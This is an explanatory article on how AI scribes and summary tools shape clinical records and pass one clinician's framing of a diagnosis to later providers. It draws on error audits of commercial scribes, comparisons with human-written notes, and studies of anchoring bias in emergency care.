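# How AI-drafted clinical notes and summaries carry one provider's framing to the next

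## How AI-drafted notes enter a patient's record and reach the next provider

A clinical record is the file of notes, letters, test results and orders that a health service keeps about a patient. Clinicians used to write or dictate the notes themselves, but many now start with a draft from an AI tool, often one that has recorded the consultation. These tools run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text and can write, summarise and answer questions. The clinician's job is to read the draft, correct it and approve it. Once approved, it becomes the record's account of the visit for everyone who wasn't there.

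An AI-drafted note can be one-sided even if every sentence in it is accurate. It may present one clinician's view of the problem as settled, or leave out facts that supported a different view, and the next provider then starts from that one-sided account.

### What a record is for and who reads it

*Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes* (Chen, Leung and Bajra, 2026) lists four purposes of a clinical note, in the order in which medicine acquired them. The note is a reminder to the doctor who wrote it. It also gives colleagues the findings and reasoning they need to take over the patient's care. It serves as a legal and billing document, under the strict rule that undocumented activity essentially did not happen. Now that many patients can read their own notes, it also has to make sense to them.

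These uses conflict because a biller wants evidence for a charge, while the next clinician mostly wants to know what the last one was thinking. Chen and colleagues cite a systematic review by Colicchio and Cimino, who found that electronic notes often fail to show how symptoms, problems and treatment fitted together in the clinician's mind. In 1968 the physician Lawrence Weed introduced the SOAP format for notes: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (examination and tests), assessment (what the clinician thinks is going on) and plan. People use the assessment and plan most, and a later variant of the format moves them to the top, so a reader in a hurry can take in the conclusion without reading the evidence for it.

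Specialists, pharmacists, home-care teams and social workers rely on the same notes, often while working outside the organisation that produced them. In *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, Togunwa and Platt (2026) describe how the text also feeds into quality dashboards, models that estimate a patient's risk, decision-support alerts, billing levels and disease registries. They argue that small omissions or changes in phrasing at the "first mile" of documentation, when a consultation becomes data, can spread through all of these systems. They base this argument on theory and scattered examples, and acknowledge that few studies have followed an AI scribe's errors downstream.

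### The documents that AI drafts

The visit note, the most familiar of these documents, records a single consultation. An intake note is the first written account of a person's problem. A nurse may write it at triage, a clinician may write it at a first appointment, or a software questionnaire may produce it before the visit. It is often written before anyone has examined the patient. A discharge summary, written for the family doctor when someone leaves hospital, describes the course of the stay, the changes in medicines and the tasks still open. A chart summary condenses many earlier notes in a patient's record for a clinician who has no time to read them all.

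AI drafting tools work from different sources. An AI scribe, which records or receives a consultation and drafts the note from it, selects from what people said. A tool that writes chart summaries selects from what earlier authors chose to write down, so its source already contains any slant those authors gave the case. Discharge summaries are mostly like chart summaries in this way, since they draw on days or weeks of ward notes.

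But some scribes now also produce patient letters, referrals and discharge letters, and can fill in fields of the record directly, according to *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (2026), an evaluation of one such tool in England. A single recording can therefore produce separate documents for the family doctor, the specialist and the patient. These documents will tend to agree because they share a source, and someone who reads all three could easily mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

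### From the conversation to the signed note

O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, a review of 57 studies, break the production of a visit note into five steps:

1. A microphone captures the conversation.
2. Speech-recognition software turns the recording into a transcript that marks who spoke.
3. An LLM writes a draft note from the transcript, sometimes with material from the patient's existing record as context.
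4. The clinician reviews, edits and approves the draft. This is sign-off, the step at which a professional becomes responsible for the text.
5. The final note goes into the record, automatically in some products and by copy-and-paste in others.

In one comparison of products that they cite, the draft of a fifteen-minute consultation was ready in about a minute.

A transcript can in principle be checked against what was said, although speech recognition often loses or garbles an "mm-hm", which can be the patient's whole answer to a question. Drafting a note means reducing a quarter of an hour of talk to a page, and O'Kane and colleagues point out that deciding what is relevant and what can safely be omitted takes judgment. Clinicians who write their own notes make that choice after seeing the patient, whereas with an AI scribe, the LLM makes a first selection and the clinician judges the result.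 The template also affects what goes into the note, and Togunwa and Platt observe that scribes inherit the templates, billing logic and specialty habits of the record systems they write into.

Context from the existing record can help the LLM interpret a vague remark about "the water tablets", but it could also bias the draft towards diagnoses already in the record.

A clinician then reviews the draft, and the main hazard is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output with less checking than it needs. Chen and colleagues warn that passive reliance on AI drafts risks this bias, even among advanced trainees. Omissions, which are things established in the source but left out of the note, are especially hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice what is missing from a page that reads well. Products differ in how long they keep audio and transcripts, and O'Kane and colleagues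 describe automatic deletion as preferable where appropriate. After deletion, a later clinician who doubts the note can't check it against the conversation.

*AI Scribes in Health Care* (Leung, Coristine and Benis, 2025) places today's tools in the middle of a three-stage progression. In the first stage, people used dictation and templates but stayed in charge of the writing. In the third, systems may document care on their own and consult a human only about exceptions.

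### How many clinicians use these tools

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, run in January and February 2026, gives the most useful breakdown of AI use by document. Of the 1,342 US physicians who answered the question, 28% used AI for visit notes, medical charts or billing codes, up from 21% in 2024, and 30% used it for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, up from 20%. Use for chart summaries rose fastest, from 12% to 28%. The categories are broad and the answers are self-reported, but many US physicians evidently use AI to write and read patient records.

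*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (American Journal of Managed Care, 2026) found that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals using Epic, a common records system, had adopted AI documentation tools. TechTarget dates that figure to June 2025 in *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools*. The figure is compatible with the AMA's lower percentages because a hospital can adopt a tool that only some of its doctors use.

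British estimates are much less settled. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, surveyed 598 general practitioners in September and October 2025 and found that 40% were using AI scribes, on average in 60% of their consultations. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 1,003 GPs in August 2025, found that only 14% were using them, a gap too large for a month of growth to explain. The two surveys recruited through different online panels of doctors. Derksen and colleagues' sample over-represented younger and male GPs, but weighting for sex and role only raised their figure to 43%. The surveys support only a rough estimate that between one in seven and two in five GPs were using AI scribes that autumn.

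All of these numbers predate the latest growth in physicians' use of AI. In *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, Vaidya (2026) reported in November that more than half of US physicians now use AI daily, according to Doximity, an online network for doctors that also offers them AI tools. That figure covers every use, including literature searches, so it does not show how many physicians use AI to draft notes.

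### Frames and factual errors

A frame is a record's account of what the problem is, which facts matter and how certain they are. Every useful note has one, since a note without any selection would be a transcript. A frame becomes a problem when it is wrong, or more certain than the evidence supports, and the reader cannot tell.

In an invented example, a patient with known heart failure tells a doctor that she has become breathless, and mentions a recent long flight and pain in one calf. The doctor signs the AI scribe's draft, which gives the problem as "heart failure exacerbation", meaning that her existing condition has got worse, and omits the flight and the calf pain.

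Those two details matter because sitting still for hours can let a blood clot form in a leg vein, often causing pain in that leg. Part of the clot can break off and lodge in the lungs, which is an emergency and also causes breathlessness. The next clinician to open the record finds a breathless patient, a known heart condition and a diagnosis that connects them. She is then less likely to consider a clot, ask about travel or look at the legs, though many careful clinicians still would.

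A checker can find a plain factual error by comparing each sentence of the note with the transcript. If the draft said the patient denied any recent travel, the transcript would contradict it. If the draft reported a normal leg examination that never took place, that would be an unsupported addition, often called a hallucination. The note in the invented example could pass this check, because the patient does have heart failure, she is breathless, and the doctor may well have thought that her heart failure explained her breathlessness.

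To catch omissions, the checker has to compare the transcript against the note and decide which of the missing details were important. That decision depends on the diagnosis the checker has in mind. Someone who suspects a clot will see that the flight belongs in the note, but someone who has accepted heart failure may dismiss it as small talk. Anyone who shares the note's framing, including the doctor who signs it, may therefore overlook what that framing left out.

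### How a label gains weight

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first information received and adjusting too little afterwards. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, explain that in medicine the anchor may be a triage label, an early test result or another clinician's impression. They distinguish anchoring from confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and favouring evidence for an idea one already holds. In the invented case, a reader who rates heart failure as too probable from the outset is anchored. If she then orders only the tests that could support heart failure, she is showing confirmation bias. Prompting a clinician to list alternatives early may reduce anchoring, whereas countering confirmation bias often requires a deliberate search for contrary evidence. Many experiments cannot distinguish the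 two biases.

Martínez and Martínez add that an anchor can help, because estimates improve when they start from an accurate base rate. When a patient with heart failure becomes breathless, heart failure is a sensible first thought, and a note that opens with it will often be right. They also consider it an open question how the diagnoses displayed prominently in record systems affect the people who read them.

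Diagnostic momentum is the tendency of a diagnosis to gain acceptance as it passes between clinicians without new evidence, whereas anchoring happens in one person's thinking. *An elderly woman with 'heart failure'* (Mull, Reilly and Myers, 2015) describes a hospital case from well before AI scribes that closely resembles the invented one. A woman came to an emergency department with two months of worsening breathlessness, a cough and weight loss. She spoke only Spanish, and her son gave the history without an interpreter. The emergency doctor handed her over to the night team as a patient with heart failure "being admitted for a heart failure exacerbation", although the department had been unable to confirm that she had ever had the condition.

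The night doctor had six other admissions and could not question the colleague who had coined that description, because the colleague's shift had ended. A radiology trainee had given a preliminary opinion that the chest X-ray was consistent with fluid congestion. By the next handover, the X-ray and a blood test were said to "confirm" heart failure as the likely diagnosis, and the problem list offered no alternative. This is an example of hardening, which means turning something tentative, planned or optional into something certain, done or ordered. On the third day, two junior doctors suggested a lung disease, but the senior physician dismissed the idea. On the fourth, old medication lists showed that the patient had been receiving a drug that suppresses the immune system, and a delayed heart scan came back normal. She had tuberculosis throughout her lungs, where doctors then also found a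 large clot. She died two weeks later.

The clot may have formed in hospital, since a default in the ordering software had replaced the preventive blood thinner that the team intended. The missing interpreter and the lost scan also contributed, so the label does not explain everything. Mull and colleagues already knew the outcome when they assigned the biases, and Martínez and Martínez cite work in which even experts on diagnostic error often disagreed about which biases a case contained. It is harder to dispute that several clinicians adopted the same two-word label as the patient was handed over, and that nobody tested it for three days.

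### What human-written records already did

Clinicians also carried framing from note to note manually through copy-forward, the reuse of text from an earlier note in a new one. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) measured it across 104 million notes that staff of one Pennsylvania health system wrote between 2015 and 2020. Their program marked a word as duplicated if it fell within a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes. By that test, 50.1% of the text was duplicated. The share rose from 33.0% for notes written in 2015 to 54.2% for notes written in 2020.

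Just under half of the repeated text (45.9%) came from a different author's note. That is nearly a quarter of all the words in these records, although shared templates account for some of it. Steinkamp and colleagues attribute the copying to the design of record systems rather than to laziness. The systems require a new document for every encounter, and copying is the main way to keep an old but important fact in view. Copying also preserves old mistakes, which can multiply until nobody can correct every copy.

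Human notes also leave things out. O'Kane and colleagues cite a nursing study in which 50.5% of the patient problems that nurses discussed aloud never reached the written record. A tired doctor typing their own note at the end of a clinic might well have left out the flight and the calf too. An AI draft should therefore be compared with the note this doctor would have written. Togunwa and Platt likewise ask how AI changes the distribution, scale and visibility of errors that records already contained. They suspect that AI errors will be more uniform across consultations and harder to spot.

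Rewording may turn out to be one of the larger differences between AI drafting and copy-and-paste. A reader who meets the same copied paragraph for the fifth time can guess that nobody has thought about it recently, and a program can count the repeated text. If an LLM restates an old diagnosis in new words, the method that Steinkamp and colleagues used would classify most of the result as new text, and a clinician could reasonably take it for a fresh opinion.

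## What changes between the conversation and the draft note

An AI scribe rewords nearly everything it keeps from a consultation, which can change the meaning. The draft may omit something important or add something unsupported. It may state a plan or a guess as fact, or record something the patient reported as something the clinician found on examination. It can also give the wrong weight to things it reports correctly.

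Any of these changes can alter the frame. Many alter only a detail, although a wrong detail can still do serious harm.

### A census of three AI scribes

In *One note in three* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues searched for every error that three commercial scribes made on the same set of consultations. Their August 2026 census covers 142 consultations, including 57 recordings of British primary-care clinicians with actors as patients and 45 simulated US outpatient visits. Fox and colleagues wrote the other 40 themselves and planted details that scribes tend to mishandle in 30 of them. The three scribes, which they call A, B and C, produced 565 notes. Half came from Scribe A, which wrote two versions of each note in different templates.

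Claude Opus 5, an LLM, then read every note twelve times alongside its transcript. On eleven passes it looked for one known type of error at a time, and on the last it looked for anything else. This produced 13,678 candidate errors, of which the model rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two LLMs from different developers, Claude Opus 5 again and GPT-5.5, reviewed each of these with instructions to reject it if they could justify doing so, and a third model settled their disagreements. After this review, 618 candidates remained. The model had often found the same error on different passes, so Fox and colleagues estimate that these represent about 265 distinct errors.

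At least one verified error appeared in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3%. Some of these errors came from the set-up, in which none of the products had access to a patient record. When a name was inaudible or nobody mentioned the patient's sex, the products often made up the missing detail. They also turned phrases like "yesterday" into calendar dates. Without these two kinds of error, the rate falls to 24.8%. Even the lower figure doesn't estimate how a scribe connected to a record system would perform, because such a scribe would have more context of every kind. The record could also contradict the conversation, which the census did not test.

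Two clinicians checked samples of the candidate findings without knowing which ones the models had accepted. A physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21 accepted findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But they also upheld all 13 rejected candidates they saw, which were drawn from those the reviewing models had rated important. The models may well have rejected many real errors, though clinicians may also tend to agree with any error suggested to them.

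The authors work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems. They used none of its products in the census and have published their prompts and findings, but the conclusion that buyers should examine scribes more closely suits their business. The census included no data from live clinical use, and no clinicians wrote notes on the same consultations for comparison. The pooled rate depends on the mix of material. A verified error appeared in 43.4% of the notes on the British recordings, compared with 13.5% of those on the ten scenarios that an author wrote without knowing about the planted details.

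### Omissions and unsupported additions

In one of the British recordings, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms were "suggestive of something called gastroenteritis". Scribe A's note included the resulting advice but not the diagnosis. Fox and colleagues found that working diagnoses were omitted in 22 consultations, always from Scribe A's notes and with both of its templates, so the product's note layout is probably the cause.

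Because the draft note omits the diagnosis, the next reader has no label to anchor on, which could help if the diagnosis was wrong. But the advice still implies gastroenteritis, and the note also omits the word "suggestive", which told the patient that the clinician wasn't certain. A reader who infers the diagnosis from the advice won't know about that uncertainty.

Other omissions don't change how the note describes the patient's problem. One clinician told a patient, who was a nurse, to stay off work, and Scribe A's plan left this out. The largest group in the census, with 111 findings across 33 consultations, concerns allergies and medicines, and many of these are also omissions. In one case, the patient answered a question about allergies and received a prescription, but the note didn't include the patient's allergy status.

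That group also contains what may be the most dangerous addition. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible on the recording, and Scribe B recorded a definite aspirin allergy. Doctors give aspirin early in a suspected heart attack, so a false allergy record could keep the patient from getting it. The note still preserves the framing of a patient with chest pain who may have a heart problem. Framing errors are therefore not always the most dangerous, but they are often harder to correct, because clinicians routinely ask about allergies but have no routine question that tests the last doctor's account of the problem.

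A reader who has the patient in the room will notice some additions. Scribe C, for example, described a patient who had introduced himself as John Smith as "a 32-year-old woman", and named another patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Reversed evidence is much harder to notice. One patient reported inflamed knees and the examination found swelling and redness, but Scribe C recorded that the patient denied having either. Swollen, red joints suggest inflammation or infection, so a reader who believes the patient has neither sign will look for a different kind of problem.

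Reversals also made up a large share of the unsupported additions in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues. They had GPT-4, a model from 2023, write 450 notes under 18 set-ups, with 25 consultations each from the same British collection that the census later used. Doctors found 191 sentences that the transcripts did not support, including 56 wrong negations and 20 statements about causes. An invented cause comes closest to an invented diagnosis, because it offers the reader an explanation of how the facts are related.

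### Hardening, and history written up as examination

In one scenario that Fox and colleagues wrote, the patient was to have an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) if reception could find a slot. Scribe C recorded the test as performed in clinic that day. The next doctor sees a completed ECG with no mention of an abnormality and may assume that the result was normal, so the test might never happen. Only the status of one test is wrong, but the error changes the frame because it makes an open question about the patient's heart look closed.

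All three products recorded planned investigations as done, in a total of 11 consultations. The same kind of error affected treatment. When a clinician offered a patient a choice between two antibiotics, Scribe C listed both as prescriptions. This error is less important, and the pharmacy's records would contradict it.

In another case, a clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, and immediately took it back: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Scribe A's note read "Thumb spica applied", and Scribe B also recorded the splint as treatment given. This type of error fits none of the published categories of scribe error. The only evidence for it is this one consultation, so nobody knows how common it is.

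The splint itself matters little, because the patient will turn up wearing a wrist brace. But clinicians also change their minds aloud about diagnoses. If a scribe treated an abandoned diagnosis the same way, the note would pass on to the next reader a diagnosis the doctor had already rejected. Fox and colleagues give no example of this happening.

During one telephone consultation, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, yet Scribe C's note had a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash. In ten consultations, Scribes B and C recorded examinations that never took place.

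When a draft SOAP note puts a patient's description of a rash in the objective section, every fact there may be right, if the patient described the rash accurately. The error is presenting the patient's report as a clinician's finding. Readers expect the objective section to contain what a clinician has seen or measured, so the description seems more certain than it would as a patient's report, and the next clinician has less reason to look again.

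In a smaller example, a patient had taken their own temperature at home. Scribe C entered it among the vital signs as an observed measurement and miswrote 37°C as 13.7°C. No reader would believe 13.7°C, but a correctly copied 37°C would have looked like an ordinary clinic reading.

The census total excludes one of the most serious changes of frame. A clinician had explained a warning sign of meningitis, a rash that does not fade under pressure, and the note recorded that rash as something the clinician had observed, although the patient's rash did fade. A later reader could mistake a much less worrying illness for a possible emergency, or at least be unsure which rash the patient had. Both reviewing models rejected this candidate, but the independent clinician judged it a genuine error and graded it critical.

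### Misplaced emphasis

In another written scenario, the clinician named sudden weight gain as a red flag, a reason for the patient to get in touch urgently. Scribe A's note linked the weight gain to the instruction to book a routine appointment, so the reader doesn't learn that the symptom calls for urgent action.

Drafts can also overemphasize minor details. Biro (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, tested two commercial scribes on scripts that a physician had edited from 11 real outpatient visits. Medical residents read the doctor's part aloud and then looked for errors in the drafts. One resident complained that a draft had picked up all the supplementary information, including asthma and a mammogram, and "harped on the steroid injections which doesn't matter". Irrelevant or misplaced text made up 25% of one product's errors and 6% of the other's.

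Whether the resident's complaint is valid depends on what the visit was for. Steroid injections can raise blood sugar, so a later doctor trying to explain a high reading might find that paragraph useful. An invented allergy is wrong for any reader, but misplaced emphasis is hard to count because competent readers with different problems in mind can disagree about what the note should emphasize.

### Why published error rates disagree

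In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), Taylor, Jost and colleagues describe a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024. Thirty-one physicians used an AI scribe in their own clinics and rated 356 of the resulting drafts, usually on the day of the visit. The pilot's results look very different from those of the other audits, partly because each study counted something different.

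| Study | Drafts | Who judged them | Omissions | Unsupported additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | 565, from three products | AI models with instructions to reject doubtful errors | 15.4% of notes; 23.1% of findings | 29.3% of findings |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356, from live clinics | The physician who saw the patient | 18% of notes | 11.5% of notes |
| Biro | 44, from two products | Residents who had read the script aloud | 83% and 54% of errors | 4% and 11% of errors |
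| Asgari and colleagues | 450, from GPT-4 | Two doctors per note, with the transcript | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 1.47% of note sentences |

The draft notes omitted an average of nearly four transcript sentences each, although the sentence-level omission rate was only 3.45%. Asgari and colleagues classed 286 of the 1,712 omissions as major, meaning they could change the diagnosis or management if left uncorrected. That is roughly two major omissions for every three notes. Unsupported additions were rarer but more often major (44%).

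Some of the variation comes from the products. Biro tested two, using the same reviewers, and found different patterns of error. The vendor's instructions to the model also matter. Asgari and colleagues cut major omissions across 25 notes from 24 to 10 by rewriting the prompt, but the number rose to 47 when they had the model extract a list of facts before writing the note.

Fox and colleagues tested how much their results depend on the reviewers. They had the stricter of their two reviewing models rejudge 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of their notes, with the same evidence and settings but a different instruction. The original instruction was to reject a candidate if rejection was at all defensible or if the model was uncertain. Under the new one, the model had to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the point corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was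 minor or arguable.

The share of candidates that the model accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of notes with at least one accepted error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. The choice of model also mattered: GPT-5.5 flagged 54.8% of the same notes under the strict instruction. None of these figures is the true error rate, because no outside standard exists to settle which reviewer is right. If a hospital compares two vendors' published error rates, the difference could easily come from the reviewers rather than the notes.

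The strict standard did not reduce all types of error equally. In the full census, the reviewing models accepted 32.2% of candidates involving a wrong dose or measurement and 24.6% of those involving fabricated content, but only 6.1% of omissions, 5.2% of cases of text under the wrong heading and 4.5% of cases of hardening. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, whereas the three types with the lowest acceptance rates require a judgement about what the note should have contained or how much certainty the evidence supported.

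The strict instruction told the models to reject anything that was "justified clinical inference" or clinically immaterial, and a frame influences both judgements. Those exclusions are reasonable in a count of clear errors, but a reviewer who shared a note's frame could apply them to whatever that frame left out. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor study by Vachhani and colleagues in which the flagged rate on the same notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when reviewers counted reasonable clinical inference as supported.

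The reviewing models rated omissions as highly important less often than other candidates. When they did give an omission that rating, they accepted it about as often as any other highly important candidate (15.3% against 15.7%). Another model pass examined 40 rejected omissions and attributed 17 of the rejections to the missing fact being immaterial and nine to it not being required in that kind of note. In ten more, the fact was elsewhere in the note, where a hurried reader might not find it. The companion study by the same group found that LLM judges, models used to check another model's output, also struggle with missing content.

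### What a physician who shares the frame can detect

Taylor's physicians reported bias in only four of the 356 notes, or 1.1%. The survey question covered only whether the note included or omitted information that might increase the risk of unfair treatment for vulnerable or legally protected groups. A note can present the wrong diagnosis as settled without treating any group unfairly, so the low figure does not show that AI drafts are almost free of slanted framing.

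The survey's other questions can be applied to the invented patient. Her doctor believes that her heart failure has worsened, and the draft reflects that view and leaves out her long flight and painful calf. For the omission question, physicians judged whether the draft left out information that they would have included in a note written without AI. This doctor wouldn't have included the flight, so he answers no. He also finds nothing made up or misattributed and has no reason to report bias, so the draft gets a perfect score, as 68% of the drafts in the pilot did.

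A physician can therefore use this survey to detect a draft that departs from their own view of the case, but not a flaw in their view that the draft repeats. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, saying that a physician's individual perspective could bias the ratings. Vendors also aim for drafts that match the physician's view. One of the prompts that Asgari and colleagues tested was for a one-sentence assessment of the main problem "as described by the physician". A scribe that follows such an instruction well will reproduce the doctor's framing, whether or not the doctor is right.

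There is a strong argument for that fidelity, since the doctor is responsible for the assessment and few would want a scribe to substitute its own. But a draft can report a doctor's opinion as an opinion. The same prompt told the model to mark each problem as active, suspected, confirmed, past or unknown, which lets the note record doubt if the doctor expressed any.

The physicians did catch serious changes in framing when the draft departed from what they had understood. One draft left out a patient's discussion of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication, which together might point to an undiagnosed illness. Another attributed a patient's history to the wrong diagnosis. The physicians gave these errors severity scores of 4 and 5 out of 5. The 18% omission rate is useful evidence of how often a scribe leaves out something its user would have written, but much weaker evidence of what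 both of them missed.

Outside reviewers are in a somewhat better position. The doctors who worked with Asgari and colleagues had not treated the patients, and they checked every transcript sentence for clinically relevant material missing from the note. But the transcript usually includes the treating clinician's explanation of the problem, which could influence what a reviewer considers relevant. In a stronger test, reviewers would read the transcript without that explanation and list the facts they would want to keep before seeing the draft. None of these four studies did this.

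The census cannot fill the gap because Fox and colleagues did not search for biased or stigmatising language. Using Taylor's 1.1%, they estimated that a dedicated search would have flagged about six of their notes. They rightly insist that because they did not measure such language, they cannot conclude it was absent. Even a dedicated search would have looked at wording about patients, and a respectfully worded note can still get the patient's illness wrong.

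### Comparison with notes that people write

Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration compared 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers, who were physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), both groups worked from audio recordings of five simulated primary-care visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The human notes scored higher on every visit. The gap was especially large for a patient with acute low back pain, where Federal Practitioner reports average scores of 43.8 out of 50 for the human notes and 20.3 for the AI notes.

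The AI scribes did worse than people in all ten areas that the raters scored, including accuracy, thoroughness and freedom from bias. Background noise and face masks widened the gap. However, Fox and colleagues cite a study of emergency-department notes by Walker and colleagues in which two raters using the original version of the scoring scale barely agreed (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would be perfect). Six raters scored each note in the veterans study, which should average out some of this disagreement, and random variation alone would be unlikely to favour people on all five visits.

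The result applies to unedited drafts. The study also compared scribes with people who had time to listen to a recording and knew their notes would be graded, unlike a doctor writing at the end of a clinic. These human note-takers had not treated the patients, so the study can't show whether a scribe conveys the treating doctor's reasoning better or worse than the doctor would.

Maxim Topaz, a Columbia University researcher who did not take part in the study, told Federal Practitioner that scribes underrepresent concerns that patients raise but that "drift past in conversation". This was his view of the technology, not a result of the study. If he is right, a scribe would tend to omit facts like the invented patient's calf pain, because she mentioned it once and the doctor didn't pursue it.

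Other comparisons are more favorable to AI. Asgari and colleagues say their best prompts produced fewer errors than human note-takers make, citing earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions in each human-written note. One of those prompts led to 54 omissions across 25 notes, or about two per note, all minor. But the human figures came from different reviewers using different rules, and the census showed how much a change of rules can alter a count. The researchers also work for Tortus AI, a scribe vendor, and started from prompts in its product. In another vendor's study, which Fox and colleagues cite, the same reviewers judged both kinds of note and found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes.

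AI-drafted notes seem less likely than conventional notes to contain text copied from earlier documents. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (2026), Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues studied 14 emergency departments in one US health system between May 2024 and June 2025. They estimated that 9.4% of AI-assisted notes contained such text, compared with 18.3% of conventional notes. Clinicians chose when to use the AI scribe, and used it for fewer than one note in ten, so the two groups of notes may have differed in other ways. For instance, when a patient has a long record, a doctor might have more to copy and also more reason to write the note without the scribe.

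Kashiouris and colleagues suggest that drafting notes from the conversation could slow the spread of outdated or mistaken text. This is plausible, since a note drafted from today's visit needs less text copied from earlier notes. But they did not check the notes for accuracy, omissions or unsupported additions. Their measure would also miss an old diagnosis that had been reworded, as would the one Steinkamp and colleagues used.

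## How an intake note steers the clinician who reads it next

An intake note can spare the patient from repeating a long story, but it also gives the next clinician an idea of the problem before they ask any questions.

### From the first account to the next decision

Suppose the invented patient with heart failure is still breathless two days after her appointment and goes to an emergency department. The emergency doctor reads "heart failure exacerbation" in her record, which doesn't mention the long flight or the painful calf.

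The note first affects what the doctor asks. She asks whether the patient has missed any tablets, gained weight or started sleeping propped up on pillows. These are good questions about heart failure, but none is likely to prompt the patient to mention her flight. The patient could still bring it up herself, though she has already told one doctor, who didn't pursue it.

The doctor orders a BNP test, which measures a hormone that the heart releases under strain. She doesn't order a lung scan or a D-dimer, a blood test that helps rule out clots. The BNP comes back high, but this barely distinguishes between the two explanations, because many people with long-standing heart failure always have a high BNP and a large clot in the lungs can raise it too. A doctor who expects heart failure could still easily read the result as confirmation. Her note then gives the same diagnosis with a test result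 beside it, and the next reader sees two doctors in agreement.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that a plausible suggestion from an AI tool can make clinicians less likely to consider rarer diagnoses. It also notes that people remember information better when they produce it themselves, so a clinician who relies on an AI scribe may recall less about a patient than one who wrote the note. If so, phoning the previous doctor is a less reliable way to check the note, because that doctor may remember little beyond what it contains.

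### When relying on the note is sound reasoning

Starting from the diagnosis in the note is often sensible. Whether the doctor is reasoning well depends on how much new evidence the note gives her and whether she counts that evidence only once.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose one in 50 breathless patients with heart failure has a clot in the lungs, so the odds of a clot are 1 to 49. Suppose also that a recent long flight together with pain in one calf is ten times as common among patients with a clot as among those without one. A patient with both then has odds of 10 to 49, or a chance of about 17%, and the doctor should clearly test for a clot.

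A triage entry might also name heart failure. If the nurse copied it from the patient's list of known conditions, it should not change the odds, because the doctor already took heart failure into account when she started from one in 50. Lowering the odds again would count the same fact twice. But if the nurse wrote it because the patient had stopped taking her water tablets and gained three kilos in a week, that is new evidence for heart failure, and the doctor can reasonably give it weight.

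Both entries look the same, so a reader can't tell them apart if the draft keeps the diagnosis but omits the reasons for it.

### When the triage entry names heart failure

The invented patient closely resembles the patients in the largest study of this effect. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined 108,019 emergency visits at 104 US Veterans Affairs facilities between 2011 and 2018. Every patient had diagnosed heart failure and arrived short of breath. Before a doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse filled in a field called "Patient Visit Reason". In 4.1% of visits, the entry named heart failure, as in "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath, congestive heart failure).

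All of these patients had heart failure in their records, so the entry mainly changed how prominent the diagnosis was when the doctor began. Ly and colleagues asked whether doctors then tested less often for a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs. They counted D-dimer tests, CT scans of the chest with contrast dye, scans comparing air and blood flow in the lungs, and ultrasounds of the legs. They excluded patients who had recently filled a prescription for a blood thinner, and adjusted for age, other illnesses, earlier clots, recent cancer or surgery, a fast heart rate, low oxygen and the number of recent admissions for heart failure. They also compared visits to the same doctor, so differences in caution between doctors cannot explain the results.

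| Adjusted result | Entry named heart failure | Entry did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any test for a clot in the lungs | 8.8% | 13.4% | 4.6 points lower |
| Time from arrival to that test, if done | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes | 15.5 minutes longer |
| BNP test | 78.0% | 71.1% | 6.9 points higher |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% | 0.15 points lower |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days of the visit | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.06 points higher, within chance |

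When the entry named heart failure, doctors tested for a clot about a third less often. They could have had a good reason, because these patients' records suggested a lower risk of a clot. Fewer of them had a previous clot, recent cancer, a fast heart rate or low oxygen, and more had recently been in hospital with heart failure.

The 30-day figures are the main evidence against that explanation. Ly and colleagues assumed that a clot present at the visit would keep causing breathlessness until someone found it. If the patients with the label had been at lower risk, a smaller share of them should have had a clot diagnosed within the month, but the rates were nearly identical. Doctors therefore seem to have tested these patients less than their risk warranted, so Ly and colleagues infer anchoring and a delay in diagnosis.

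The 30-day comparison is somewhat uncertain, with a margin of error from 0.23 points lower to 0.36 points higher. At the low end, the labelled patients would have had about a fifth fewer clots, which might justify part of the drop in testing but probably not all of it. Some clots may also have formed after the visit, such as during a hospital stay, and these could hide a lower risk on arrival. But doctors who test less may never find some clots, which would make the labelled group's risk look lower than it was.

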